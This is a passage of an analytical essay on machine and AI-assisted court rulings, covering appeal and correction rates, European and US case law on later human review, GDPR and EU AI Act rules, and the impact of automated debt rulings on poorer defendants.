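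Most corrections happen before a case reaches a tribunal. Southend City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* records 3,198 formal complaints, after which the council cancelled 2,151 penalties and upheld 929. Only 54 cases went on to the tribunal. Croydon Council's *TMA Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2026) records 33,978 formal complaints and 771 cancellations. Adjudicators allowed about a tenth of the 1,209 appeals in Croydon, so it is hard to argue that the council wrongly rejected most of the complaints. Southend may make more mistakes, forgive more readily, or count differently. A council's cancellation rate alone is therefore very weak evidence of its error rate.

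### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies the same idea to decisions that software makes in large numbers, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Platforms, except those run by small companies, must accept free electronic complaints for at least six months after a decision, and may not resolve them by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

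The Act deals with the problem of the reversal rate more directly than most court systems do. Platforms must publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The platforms produce these indicators themselves, so their value depends on how they test the tools. Users also have different reasons to complain than a defendant in a money claim. They notice at once that a post has vanished, which makes *n* high, but many will post something else instead of complaining.

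### What would raise each term

A court could change several parts of its procedure to make appeals correct more errors. The table shows the effect of making some of these changes, one at a time, in court A. All the figures are invented and based on the assumption that baseless appeals rise in proportion to other appeals.

| Change | Mistakes corrected, out of 800 | Cases a judge looks at, out of 10,000 |
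|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 148 |
| A second notice raises *n* from 0.7 to 0.85 | 54 | 180 |
| A reviewer who has not seen the machine's ruling raises *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | 148 |
| A free, one-click objection triples *a* to 0.3 | 134 | 444 |
| A judge glances at every ruling and catches one mistake in ten | 80 | 10,000 |

Default human review removes *n* and *a* from the calculation, because nobody has to ask for it. Even a reviewer who catches only one mistake in ten corrects more than the appeal right did. But reviewing every ruling takes 833 hours at five minutes each, while 148 appeals take 148 hours at an hour each. Appeals find more mistakes per hour because the losers have already done some of the searching. A court with little money might therefore reserve default review for types of claim, such as consumer loans, in which people rarely appeal and errors are likely.

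In Medicare Advantage, part of the appeal process is automatic. If an insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer. Insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and in the public marketplaces where individuals buy cover have no such step. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, against 47 per cent in Medicaid and 43 per cent in the marketplaces. The inspector general has suggested that insurers look harder at their refusals when they know an outsider will see the file. Another possibility is that Medicare Advantage insurers refuse more carelessly in the first place, and the percentages don't show which explanation is right. The automatic step also doesn't help the large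 majority who never make the first appeal.

The contrast between Estonia's objections and British Columbia's rare judicial reviews suggests that one-click objection and the absence of a fee both affect *a*. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal charges nothing, takes nearly 95 per cent of its cases fully online, and decides most of them on paper. It registered 24,357 appeals in a year with 21 part-time adjudicators and a chief, so human review on this scale need not be expensive when the disputes are narrow. But an appeal without a fee is still not free if the loser gives up something else by bringing it, as the London discount shows.

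**Pausing enforcement** during an appeal helps people for whom time matters. Otherwise, a wronged debtor may pay to avoid a bailiff's visit and then see little point in appealing. London motorists whose papers were lost in the post can make a formal statement to a court centre, which halts enforcement and returns the case to the stage where the post failed. The court does not check whether the statement is true. Adjudicators dealt with 5,755 referrals from such statements in 2024–25 and ordered the motorist to pay in 773 of them. Many of those motorists had misunderstood the procedure or had repeatedly claimed that replies never came. A pause makes the creditor wait longer, which matters to a plumber owed 900 euros, though a small payment into court would protect him. The model also ignores how long a correction takes, so it counts a patient who wins after weeks without rehabilitation the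 same as one who wins the next day.

**Hiding the machine's ruling from the reviewer** is meant to raise *r* by avoiding automation bias. It suits a rehearing, where the parties present the case afresh, but hardly suits an appeal on stated grounds, where the loser has to say what the ruling got wrong. In such an appeal, the reviewer could at least form a provisional view before reading the ruling, as the pathologists did with their estimates. The gain may be modest where errors come from missing evidence. Southend's staff presumably knew they were reviewing their own council's penalties, and still cancelled two-thirds of those that motorists formally challenged.

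**Random audits** measure *e*, which is needed to calculate the corrected share, and leave *n*, *a* and *r* unchanged. An audit of one ruling in fifty would find about 16 mistakes in court A. Because of sampling error, the estimated error rate could fall anywhere between roughly 4 and 12 per cent. Even with this imprecise estimate, the court could calculate that its 45 reversals had corrected between about 4 and 11 per cent of the mistakes. The audit would also have a good chance of distinguishing court A from court B.

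An auditor who reads only the file will still miss a customer who paid in cash and never answered the claim. To find such cases, the court would have to telephone or visit the silent defendants in its sample and ask what happened.

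## Whether a later human hearing makes a machine ruling lawful

A right of appeal can make a scheme lawful even if most wrong rulings are left in place. Judges deciding whether a flawed first ruling is acceptable have mostly asked whether the loser could get a proper hearing afterwards, and rarely how many losers do. The flaws in those cases were human. A medical council sat in private, a trial judge had already investigated the accused, a mayor's village got part of its income from the fines he imposed, and a police judge knew no law. Each time, the authorities argued that a better court could hear the case afterwards.

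A government that let software decide the dispute over the plumber's bill would give the customer the same answer. The government's chances of success would depend mainly on whether the software had replaced a court and how much of the case a judge could reopen.

### Two doctors without a public hearing

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, in civil and criminal cases. The main rule on repairing a defective first ruling comes from *Albert and Le Compte* (1983), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Belgium's medical association had disciplined two doctors, suspending Alfred Albert and striking Herman Le Compte off its register. Its appeals council heard such cases in private.

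The Court held that a professional body may rule first even if it falls short of Article 6, provided that a court with "full jurisdiction" can review the ruling. That court must itself meet Article 6 and be able to decide questions of fact as well as law. Belgium lost because the only stage held in public was before its Court of Cassation, which could not re-examine the facts or consider whether the penalty fitted the misconduct.

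A European parliament could try to use this rule by moving small claims from the courts to an agency whose software ruled first. A rehearing before a judge would probably satisfy the test. Judicial review as now available in British Columbia would be much riskier, because the reviewing court often has to accept findings of fact that it thinks are wrong. However, the European Court of Human Rights has not always required a full review. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), it accepted a narrower review of a planning decision, partly because the inspector had followed a procedure much like a court's. The case for narrower review would be weaker if software had read two written statements and produced a figure.

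The Court also accepted that a doctor could give up his right to a public hearing, if he did so freely and unequivocally. Albert had never asked for one, but the Court did not take this as proof that he had given up the right. A customer who ignores a letter is in a somewhat different position, since a state can expect people to answer a claim that has reached them. But her silence is poor evidence that she agreed to let a machine decide it.

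### The stricter rule for ordinary courts

A year later, in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend the doctors' rule to ordinary courts. Three judges in Oudenaarde had convicted a sales manager of a long list of offences, and one of them had earlier led the secret preliminary investigation. An appeal court in Ghent, whose impartiality nobody disputed, reduced the main sentence from five years to three.

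Belgium argued that only the Ghent court had to meet Article 6. Its Court of Cassation had ruled that April, in a similar case called *Blaise*, that a first-instance court need not satisfy Article 6 if the accused can appeal to a court that does and that can review every question of fact and law. The legal case for machine rulings with a human appeal uses the same reasoning.

The European Court rejected the argument that a later appeal justifies less protection at first instance. It reasoned that Article 6 primarily concerns courts of first instance and does not oblige states to have appeal courts, and that states create appeal courts to give people more protection. The medical councils were different because they were outside the ordinary court system.

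The Court accepted that a higher court can sometimes repair an earlier breach. The Ghent appeal court had not done so, because the defect lay in who had sat on the first court, and the appeal judges had only changed the sentence instead of annulling the whole judgment for that reason. On this reasoning, an appeal judge who cuts the customer's debt from 900 euros to 600 would not repair the lack of a judge at first instance, but setting the ruling aside and hearing the case from the beginning might.

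Belgium also argued that its smaller courts were overworked. Their caseload had more than doubled since 1970 without any extra judges, and Oudenaarde had six or seven judges available. The Court replied that states must organise their legal systems to comply with Article 6. This reply weakens any government defence of machine rulings that rests mainly on court backlogs.

A European county court that replaced its judges with software for small claims would therefore start from a weak position. But De Cubber faced years in prison, and the Court generally allows states more latitude in civil disputes. The Court was also concerned that one of De Cubber's judges might have already made up his mind, having repeatedly questioned him and ordered his detention, whereas software would have no such history with the parties.

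That concern arises again if the software that made the first ruling also prepares the file for the appeal. Belgian law barred an investigating judge from hearing the appeal, because he would be reviewing his own work. By the same logic, a court should not let that software summarise the case for the appeal judge, as Shanghai's planned software might.

Because the law distinguishes between courts and other bodies, a government might be able to make an unlawful scheme lawful by moving the same software from a court to an agency, even though the people whose cases it decides would notice no difference.

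### The mayor and the coal miner

In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a later rehearing does not make up for a first judge who is not neutral. An Ohio mayor had convicted a motorist of two traffic offences and fined him $50 for each. Fines and fees from the mayor's court supplied between 37 and 51 per cent of the village's revenue in the years 1964 to 1968. Ohio argued that the motorist could have a rehearing in a county court. The justices answered that the prospect of a reversal would not make the mayor less keen to convict, and that in any event the motorist had a right to a neutral judge "in the first instance".

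Four years later, in *North v. Russell* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a rehearing as the remedy for a different defect, a judge's lack of legal training. Lonnie North was charged with drunk driving in the police court of Lynch, a small Kentucky town. The judge, C. B. Russell, was a coal miner. He denied North the jury that state law guaranteed and sentenced him to 30 days in jail, which state law did not allow for a first offence.

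The Court upheld Kentucky's system by six votes to two. An appeal automatically wiped out the conviction, and the case began again before a judge who was a lawyer. The defendant had to file within 30 days but did not have to point to any mistake. The majority left open whether a judge without legal training could jail someone where no rehearing was available.

The majority, which found the system lawful because of this right to a new trial, also assumed that police judges told people about it. The dissenters doubted that North had heard of it. He was jailed right after sentencing and got out the next day only because another court ordered his release. They thought he would hardly have spent the night in jail if he had known that asking for a new trial would free him.

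Some states have offered defendants less than Kentucky did. ABA Journal's *Can a nonlawyer judge send you to jail?* cites a Sixth Amendment Center count of 22 states in which nonlawyers judged minor offences that could lead to jail. In 14 of them, defendants had a right to a rehearing before a judge who was a lawyer. In the other eight, they could only appeal on the first court's record.

### Whether software resembles the mayor or the miner

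The majority reconciled the two cases by saying that *Ward* was about bias and *North* about training. The dissenters saw no meaningful difference between a trial made unfair by the judge's bias and one made unfair by his ignorance of the law.

If the distinction holds, a defender of machine rulings would want to show that the machine resembles the miner. A current language model can probably recite more Kentucky law than Russell could, whatever its other faults. Its neutrality depends on who runs it. A public court with nothing to gain from the result could rely on *North*. A private company that depends on creditors for its cases, as critics said of e-Court, would be more like the mayor, and under *Ward* even a generous rehearing would not make its rulings lawful. The same would apply to a council that configured software to rule on the council's own parking penalties.

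There are good arguments for letting a rehearing make up for flaws in the first stage. The Supreme Court noted, quoting an earlier Kentucky case, that a quick first trial lets the defendant learn the prosecution's case without revealing their own. The plumber's customer could likewise learn from a machine ruling which of her points had failed, and prepare better evidence for the judge. She loses little if the judge decides the case completely afresh, the rehearing is free and the debt is suspended in the meantime.

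The comparison with the miner has limits. Russell could look at North, ask him a question and notice a misunderstanding. He lived in the town and held a four-year post, so people knew whom to blame. His mistakes affected only a town of at most 3,000 people, whereas an error in a national system recurs in every similar claim. A rehearing corrects that error only for the person who asks for one.

The majority in *North* did not examine how many people used the rehearing. On its reasoning, a scheme that corrects one mistake in eighteen is as lawful as one that corrects nearly all of them, as long as the right to a rehearing is unconditional and people know about it. The EU's consumer rulings on payment orders are more realistic because they take into account any significant risk that consumers will not object.

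Both American cases were criminal. For a civil claim, a court would probably apply a test the Supreme Court had set out by 1976, which weighs what the parties stand to lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the public. With 900 dollars at stake, the test could favour the machine ruling, but courts running such a scheme would not know the risk of error without an audit.

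### A judge who did not hear the witnesses

Sign-off poses a related problem, since the person who approves every ruling may rely on someone else's work. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a man charged with illegally receiving a gun asked the court to exclude his statements because, he said, federal agents had promised to drop the charge if he cooperated. The agents denied it. A magistrate, a judicial officer who assists federal judges, heard the witnesses and believed the agents. The judge then read the transcript, heard the lawyers' arguments and adopted the magistrate's finding without hearing the witnesses himself.

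The law required the judge to decide afresh any point to which a party objected, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not require a rehearing. It upheld the judge's ruling by five votes to four, reasoning that the procedure was constitutional because the judge made the final decision and could reject the magistrate's findings or call the witnesses again.

*Raddatz* gives considerable support to schemes like Schwartz's for Californian discovery disputes, in which a judge decides afresh only the points a party contests. It also helps defenders of AI-drafted judgments because it allows a judge to give a draft as much weight as it deserves.

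The analogy to magistrates is weakest where the parties disagree about what happened. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result, described the judge as a backup check on a magistrate who had seen and heard the witnesses. If software drafts a ruling from the plumber's and the customer's statements, and a judge approves it from the same statements, nobody has heard either of them. Federal judges also appoint magistrates and can remove them, which gives them more control than most courts have over a commercial language model.

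The majority also thought a judge was unlikely to reject a magistrate's view of a witness without hearing that witness, since doing so could raise serious constitutional questions. This makes sense for a human magistrate. If courts applied it to software, however, a judge could approve the software's draft by reading it but could reject it only after holding a hearing, which would add to automation bias.

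Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, suggested a better rule, and Justice Lewis Powell agreed with him. A judge should hear the witnesses when a case depends on whom to believe and the record cannot settle that. Otherwise the judge should give an independent view of the facts and explain why no hearing was necessary. A court could apply this rule to AI drafts with few changes.

### Rules written for automated decisions

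Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals, but not companies, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as an order to pay 900 euros does. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that rest on explicit consent, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards must include the right to have a person intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

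In those cases the GDPR accepts later human involvement as a safeguard. Belgium made a similar argument in Strasbourg and lost. Meeting the GDPR does not satisfy Article 6 of the Convention, so a European court has to comply with both. Latvia's automated payment orders rest on a statute and can probably use the exception for decisions authorised by law, if 30 days to object is a suitable safeguard. Member states can also restrict the right under Article 22 to protect court proceedings or the enforcement of civil claims. An arbitration clause in small print, like those that sent debtors to e-Court, would hardly amount to explicit consent.

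The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know more about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

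This reasoning could also apply to sign-off. If a judge nearly always adopts the software's draft, a party could argue that the draft was the real decision and the signature a formality. The analogy is uncertain, because the Court was concerned that neither of two companies might have to explain the score, whereas a judge has the whole file and must answer for the ruling. Still, a court that wanted to defend its drafting software would need to show how often and how substantially judges depart from the drafts.

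The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI for the administration of justice as high-risk and imposes strict duties of transparency and human oversight on it (The Portugal Post, 2026). The category covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems in out-of-court dispute resolution. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that AI may support judges but final decision-making must remain human. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties of their own, and the Act's list of banned practices does not include machine rulings.

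An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for this category to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it may never cover a simple payment order system. It will cover a language model that summarises the evidence for a judge.

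Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. It makes no exception for small sums or for rulings that a judge could later rehear. Spain prohibits judicial decisions made without human supervision. In May 2026, its judicial council opened disciplinary proceedings against a judge who had uploaded a case to ChatGPT to draft a judgment, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026).

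The table applies these rules to the four basic designs. Several entries are predictions, because no court has tested them.

| Rule | (a) Software rules, a person hears the case on request | (b) Software drafts, a person signs | (c) Software guides and sorts, a person decides | (d) Order stands unless someone objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6, ordinary courts | Probably not, unless both sides clearly agree | Yes, if the judge really decides | Yes | Probably, if the notice arrives and objecting is easy |
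| Article 6, bodies outside the courts | Yes, if a court can review facts and law | Yes | Yes | Probably, on the same conditions |
| US due process | Possibly, with a neutral operator and an unconditional rehearing | Yes, on the reasoning in *Raddatz* | Yes | Probably |
| GDPR Article 22 | Only under an exception | Yes, unless the signature is a formality | Yes, if the sorting does not settle the case | Only under an exception, if no person decides |
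| EU AI Act | No express ban, but contrary to the recital | Yes, as high-risk | Yes, high-risk if it analyses facts or law | Yes, if simple rules produce the order |
| Italy's Law 132 | No | Yes, if the judge decides | Yes | Not without a judge |

The American entry for (d) draws partly on a footnote in *Ward*, where the justices left open whether a mayor acting in an essentially clerical role could accept a voluntary guilty plea. An uncontested payment order looks similar, but a plea requires the person to say something.

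### Recent rulings on hidden delegation

No court seems to have ruled on a scheme that openly gives the first decision to software. In July 2026 Justice Opperman of the High Court in Johannesburg wrote of finding no case anywhere that accepted AI as a decision-maker, according to City Lawyer. The remark came in an appeal over the maintenance of two children. The appellant's lawyers had listed up to 11 references in the first judgment that they could not verify, according to Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026).

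The court thought AI was the most plausible source of some of these references but made no finding, because the acting judge had not had a chance to respond. It referred the matter to a professional body. Opperman added that if a machine had been the true decision-maker, the ruling would have infringed section 34 of the South African constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court. This comment on a hypothetical case is not binding, but it bears directly on whether a human appeal can make a machine ruling lawful, because Opperman would have found a breach even though the appellant was already before a full bench of human judges.

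Unlike the American courts in *LaPaglia* and *Phillips*, a Québec court reached a finding. On 22 April 2026 the Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in a dispute between an association of care homes and the public health service. It held that the arbitrator had delegated his decision-making to AI, in breach of the procedure the parties had agreed, according to Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the arbitrator said he had not meant to alter the substance of his reasoning and had trusted the AI service without checking the authorities it supplied.

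The court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, without checking whether the award was correct and could stand. This fits the European view that a case should be heard afresh when there was a defect in who decided it. But the ruling rests on what these parties had agreed, so it would be of little help to someone who had agreed to use the AI Arbitrator. The blog Administrative Law Matters nevertheless treats the case as a warning to anyone who decides disputes, including public officials.

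A criminal appeal court went further on weaker evidence. According to the AI Incident Database, it annulled a judgment and sent the case to another judge because a leftover sentence made it more likely that the first judge had delegated the decision. It also barred the prosecution from introducing videos at the new trial that prosecutors had left out of the first. The court objected that the first judge had not recorded which tool he used or why, so the parties could not trace his reasoning. The appeal court in Cagliari drew the opposite conclusion from similar traces in the Oristano ruling, which suggests that the outcome can depend on who has to prove what.

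Appeals can also catch errors in a ruling without settling who wrote it. In *Shahid v. Essam*, the Court of Appeals of Georgia, in the United States, voided a trial judge's decision because it relied on fictitious cases, according to *Gageler's AI crystal ball* in Capital Brief. In most of these disputes, the losing side could point to a visible error, such as a nonexistent case or a sentence left over from a chatbot.

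## Whether automated rulings would fall mainly on poorer people

A scheme can satisfy most of the legal tests even if nearly everyone who never reaches a judge is poor, because those tests mainly concern whether a proper hearing was available. Critics of machine rulings fear two-tier justice, in which some people get a human judge and others in practice get only a machine.

Some people argue that courts will automate small, numerous claims, that most of these concern debt, rent or benefits, and that most of the defendants are poor. They add that poor people are the least likely to appeal, so wrong rulings against them will usually stand. The evidence is stronger for some of these points than for others.

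### Small claims are mostly debt claims

Automation tends to start with small claims. Estonia and Latvia cap the sums that creditors can claim through payment orders, e-Court handled claims for unpaid bills, and Briggs would begin with cases like a dispute over a kettle. But the American Arbitration Association's $2,500 fee keeps small claims away from its AI Arbitrator, and Schwartz would offer her AI referee only where both sides have lawyers.

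The claim about debt is the best supported. The American research organisation Pew Charitable Trusts reports in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that debt suits grew from under 1.7 million in 1993, or one in nine civil cases, to about 4 million in 2013, or one in four. That is probably an undercount, because it leaves out debt cases in small claims courts. Its *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) gives a figure of up to 4.7 million for 2022.

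A few companies bring many of these cases. In Massachusetts, creditors brought 146,000 consumer debt cases in 2025, and nine companies filed more than three-quarters of them, according to GBH News' *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026). Most of the nine used the small claims court. The three largest were debt buyers, which buy unpaid debts, sometimes for less than a cent on the dollar, and try to collect the full amount. One of them, LVNV Funding, filed 23 per cent of the 2025 debt suits in the four states covered by Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

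England and Wales look similar. Registry Trust, which keeps the public register of judgments, counted 322,076 new judgments against consumers between April and June in its *Q2 2026 Summary* (2026). The median judgment was £602, and 45 per cent were for less than £500, so most would fall under any limit a legislature is likely to set for machine rulings.

The argument fits rent and benefits less well. A claim for unpaid rent is an ordinary debt claim, but Briggs would keep human judges for cases that put someone's home at risk. Benefit disputes generally go to agencies and tribunals instead of the civil courts, although software could be used there too, as in Nevada's plan for AI drafts in unemployment appeals.

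### Whether the defendants are mostly poor

People on low incomes face more debt claims than others. Pew's 2020 study cites a national survey in which collectors were three times as likely to have contacted people in the lowest income group as people in the highest. People with lower incomes were also more likely to have faced a debt suit. Registry Trust's *Annual Review 2025* (2025) reports that judgments in England and Wales cluster in areas that official indices rank as deprived.

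None of this shows that most defendants are poor, so it is safer to describe them as "disproportionately poor" than "mostly poor". A group can face twice the average risk and still make up a minority of defendants. Some of the poorest people cannot get credit, and much of the recent rise in English claims comes from parking charges, which fall on people with cars.

Income explains only part of the pattern in debt cases. Pew Charitable Trusts (2024) found that creditors in Oregon sue Black and Latino residents 30 per cent more often than white residents, and that the gap exists at every level of neighbourhood income. *Debt collection lawsuits*, from The Journalist's Resource, cites a 2024 paper in which Black and Hispanic borrowers were 52 per cent more likely than white and Asian borrowers to have a debt judgment against them, after controls for income, credit scores and overdue debt.

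### Who answers a claim

Few figures show how often losing parties appeal at different income levels, so the best available substitute is data on which defendants respond to claims. *California Debt Collection Lawsuits, Geography, Credit, and Race/Ethnicity* (Jiménez, Raba and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of about 36,000 debt cases from four Californian counties between 2017 and 2020, and estimates each defendant's ethnicity from their surname and neighbourhood.

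| Defendants | Rate of lawsuits, compared with white residents | Answered the claim | Lost by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | About 7.5% | 67% |
| Asian | 1.45 | 8.3% | 66% |
| Hispanic | 2.7 | 4.8% | 72% |
| Black | 2.7 | Above the 5.9% average | 74% |

Hispanic residents were therefore about 2.9 times as likely as white residents to lose a debt case by default (2.7 × 72/67). Nearly all of that difference comes from how often creditors sued them, and very little from how they responded. Even the groups that answered most often lost about two-thirds of their cases by default. If the same is true of income, machine rulings would fall mainly on poorer people because companies sue them more, and the claim that poor people appeal least matters less to the argument than its supporters think.

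Defendants with a lawyer are much more likely to answer. Only 3.3 per cent of the Californian defendants had one, and the rest answered in 2.9 per cent of cases. Since the overall rate was 5.9 per cent, nearly everyone with a lawyer must have answered, supplying about half of all the answers. This doesn't prove that lawyers cause people to respond, since someone who hires a lawyer has usually decided to fight already. In a Utah study that Pew cites, 53 per cent of debt defendants with a lawyer won, against 19 per cent of the rest, but lawyers may take on the stronger cases.

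Court fees can also deter people from contesting a debt. Californian courts charge at least $225 to file an answer, though people can apply for a waiver. Unless the court refunded the fee, someone disputing $300 of a debt would have to be at least 75 per cent sure of winning for it to be worth paying.

The evidence on language and housing is weaker. The low response rate among Hispanic defendants would fit a language barrier, but a surname does not show which language a person reads. Moving house could matter because a debt buyer in California can sue up to four years after the last payment, and may still be using the address the original lender had on file. That would affect homeowners less than tenants who move often. GBH News also mentions fear, work, child care, and not recognising the name of a debt buyer.

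Courts can get more defendants to respond. Greiner and Matthews (2015), in *The Problem of Default, Part I*, ran a randomised trial with defendants in Boston debt cases. Each of the two kinds of mailing they tested roughly doubled the share of defendants who took part in their case. A letter should have made little difference if defendants were failing to respond purely by choice, because they knew they owed the money.

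### Three complaints, and a machine as accurate as a judge

People who object to two-tier justice may think that the machine will make more mistakes than a judge, that it is wrong to give some people a machine and others a judge however accurate the machine is, or that cheap rulings will mainly help companies that sue in bulk. A machine that got exactly as many cases right as a judge would remove only the first objection.

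The complaint about mistakes then disappears if the machine is as accurate for each group as it is on average. Even if a judge and a machine were each wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the machine's errors might fall mostly on people who write badly. A court can test for some of this. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, replaced the defendants' names in 155 debt cases with names that readers associate with different ethnic groups and genders, and their software's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. But the software was checking documents for dates and sums, and a model that weighed two people's accounts of a leaking pipe would have more room for bias.

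The complaint about unequal treatment still stands. A judge can question the defendant and must answer for the ruling under her own name, which some defendants value even if they lose. The complaint is strongest when a limit in euros or pounds decides who gets a judge, because a sum that is small for one person can ruin another. Pew's 2020 study notes that two in five American adults could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. Its 2026 report describes a woman in Michigan who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill that she didn't know she owed. Briggs would keep human judges for people who face financial ruin, but a limit based on the sum claimed cannot identify them.

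This complaint is harder to make if automated rulings are as accurate as judges' and arrive a year sooner, because someone who cares only about results will ask what the customer has lost. One loss is leniency, such as time to pay, but a court could still leave those decisions to a person.

The complaint that automation makes debt collection cheap still applies, and may become stronger, even if every ruling is correct. Suppose a debt buyer holds 10,000 genuine debts of 200 euros each and expects to recover an average of 80 euros per debt after a ruling. If each ruling costs the buyer 100 euros in fees and staff time, it will not sue. If a machine cuts that cost to 40 euros, the buyer will sue all 10,000 people and can expect to gain 400,000 euros.

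It isn't obvious that anyone is wronged here, since the debtors owe the money and the plumber benefits from the same low price. But 4.1 million of the 5.4 million judgments on Registry Trust's register remain unpaid. In Massachusetts, interest on a judgment runs at 12 per cent a year, so an unpaid judgment for $1,000 grows by $120 in the first year. Lenders who can collect cheaply also have less reason to check whether a borrower can repay. The Estonian judges had this worry about payday loans.

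This is a complaint about debt law, and a legislature could address it without changing the software. It could charge higher fees to claimants who file thousands of claims, or lower the interest. Fourteen American states automatically protect some of the money in a debtor's bank account, and Virginia, the latest of them, protects $1,000.

### People who get no hearing now

The best reply to the critics is that the people they want to protect hardly ever get a judge's attention today. For example, the Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. Court lawyers spend about four minutes on each, although a file runs to about 55 pages and they have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

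Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which a debt buyer had obtained a default judgment there. They found that the court should have refused 4 per cent outright, for example because the debt was too old, and should have reduced the sum in 10 per cent. Another 32 per cent contained errors that the company should have corrected first. Of the 92 cases they sampled at the request stage, six had defects serious enough to bar a judgment, but the court refused none of the 92 on the grounds they examined.

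Connecticut has a similar problem. Since 2011 the state has required debt buyers to file more complete evidence. Researchers who checked 88 debt buyer lawsuits from 2021 and 2022 found none that met all the requirements, according to The Journalist's Resource, yet the debt buyers won most of them by default.

Software might do better than this. In a controlled test, the Los Angeles tool was more accurate than unaided law students on all seven requirements, even though it ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model. So for silent defendants, a machine seems unlikely to make more mistakes than the present system, at least where the task is to check a creditor's papers against a list.

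The reply works much less well for defendants who do respond, because a person currently reads their evidence without their having to appeal. The reply also doesn't establish that software should rule. The law students who used the tool did better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, so a court could get most of the benefit while people still made the decisions.

### Garfield AI and the small creditor

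Supporters also argue that a quick, free ruling would help small claimants, who may be poor themselves. A cleaner with an unpaid invoice or a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit often gives up because suing takes too much time and money.

An English trial in May 2026 gives this some support. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelancer, sued a hospitality business for unpaid fees for human resources work, with the help of Garfield AI, an AI law firm licensed by the solicitors' regulator. The software wrote the letters before the claim, prepared the court papers and helped her answer a counterclaim. Garfield then instructed a junior barrister, who represented her at a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court. The judge awarded her £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim, according to the Law Gazette. NDTV reports that she paid about £400 for the service.

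The court has not published the judgment, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed. Both sides had barristers, and a human judge decided. Still, the case shows that a tool can get a small creditor to trial against a business defendant. Garfield says users have started more than 600 claims and recovered £500,000, or about £830 per claim. Most of the claims settled before a ruling, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*. By comparison, claimants filed 571,250 county court claims in one quarter of 2026.

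Large creditors can use similar software. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told The Journalist's Resource that AI certainly makes filing in bulk easier and quicker, though nobody can measure how much of the recent rise in filings it explains.

Defendants have less help of this kind. Anyone can ask a free chatbot for advice, as Briggs has done, and researchers at Stanford University (2026) have new funding to test ways of helping people without lawyers defend themselves in Los Angeles. But a creditor knows there is a dispute, chooses when to start, and can pay for the tool out of the money it recovers. A defendant has to open the letter, realise that she may have a defence and find help within a couple of weeks, and winning brings in no money to pay for that help.

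### Companies that choose a machine

Well-off parties can also choose machine rulings. Businesses that agree to use the AI Arbitrator have the money and lawyers to go elsewhere. If they prefer the AI Arbitrator because it is faster, a machine's ruling is hard to call second-class in itself.

There is little evidence for this reply so far, since the AI Arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, and a human arbitrator has to approve each one. Those businesses would also be choosing between two routes, whereas a borrower who misses a deadline has made no such choice. A fairer test would be to ask debt buyers to accept the same software, with the same deadlines, for claims that consumers bring against them. If they refused, their enthusiasm for it as claimants would count for much less.

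### A free choice of a human judge

The simplest remedy is to let either party choose a judge at no extra cost. For people who respond, this would remove most of the complaint about unequal treatment. The choice is real only if the wait for a judge is also bearable. A defendant may not mind waiting two years, but a worker owed wages will probably choose the automated ruling.

The choice does almost nothing for people who stay silent, as most of e-Court's debtors did. A court therefore has to decide how to treat silence, and that decision matters more than the price of the choice.

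The Netherlands now has a cheap procedure, run by human judges, for the kind of debts that e-Court used to handle. Some district courts have a "resolution judge", who helps people agree on repayment plans with health insurers, housing associations and energy suppliers, according to the judiciary's website, Rechtspraak. The court invites the debtor by letter, WhatsApp message or email, and a municipal debt counsellor attends the hearing to help make the plan realistic. In an experiment that runs from 2025 to the end of 2027, one party can also bring certain disputes of up to 5,000 euros without the other's agreement. Help with a repayment plan is more useful to someone who can't pay the whole debt at once than an accurate ruling from a judge or a machine.

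### Automation that can only hurt companies

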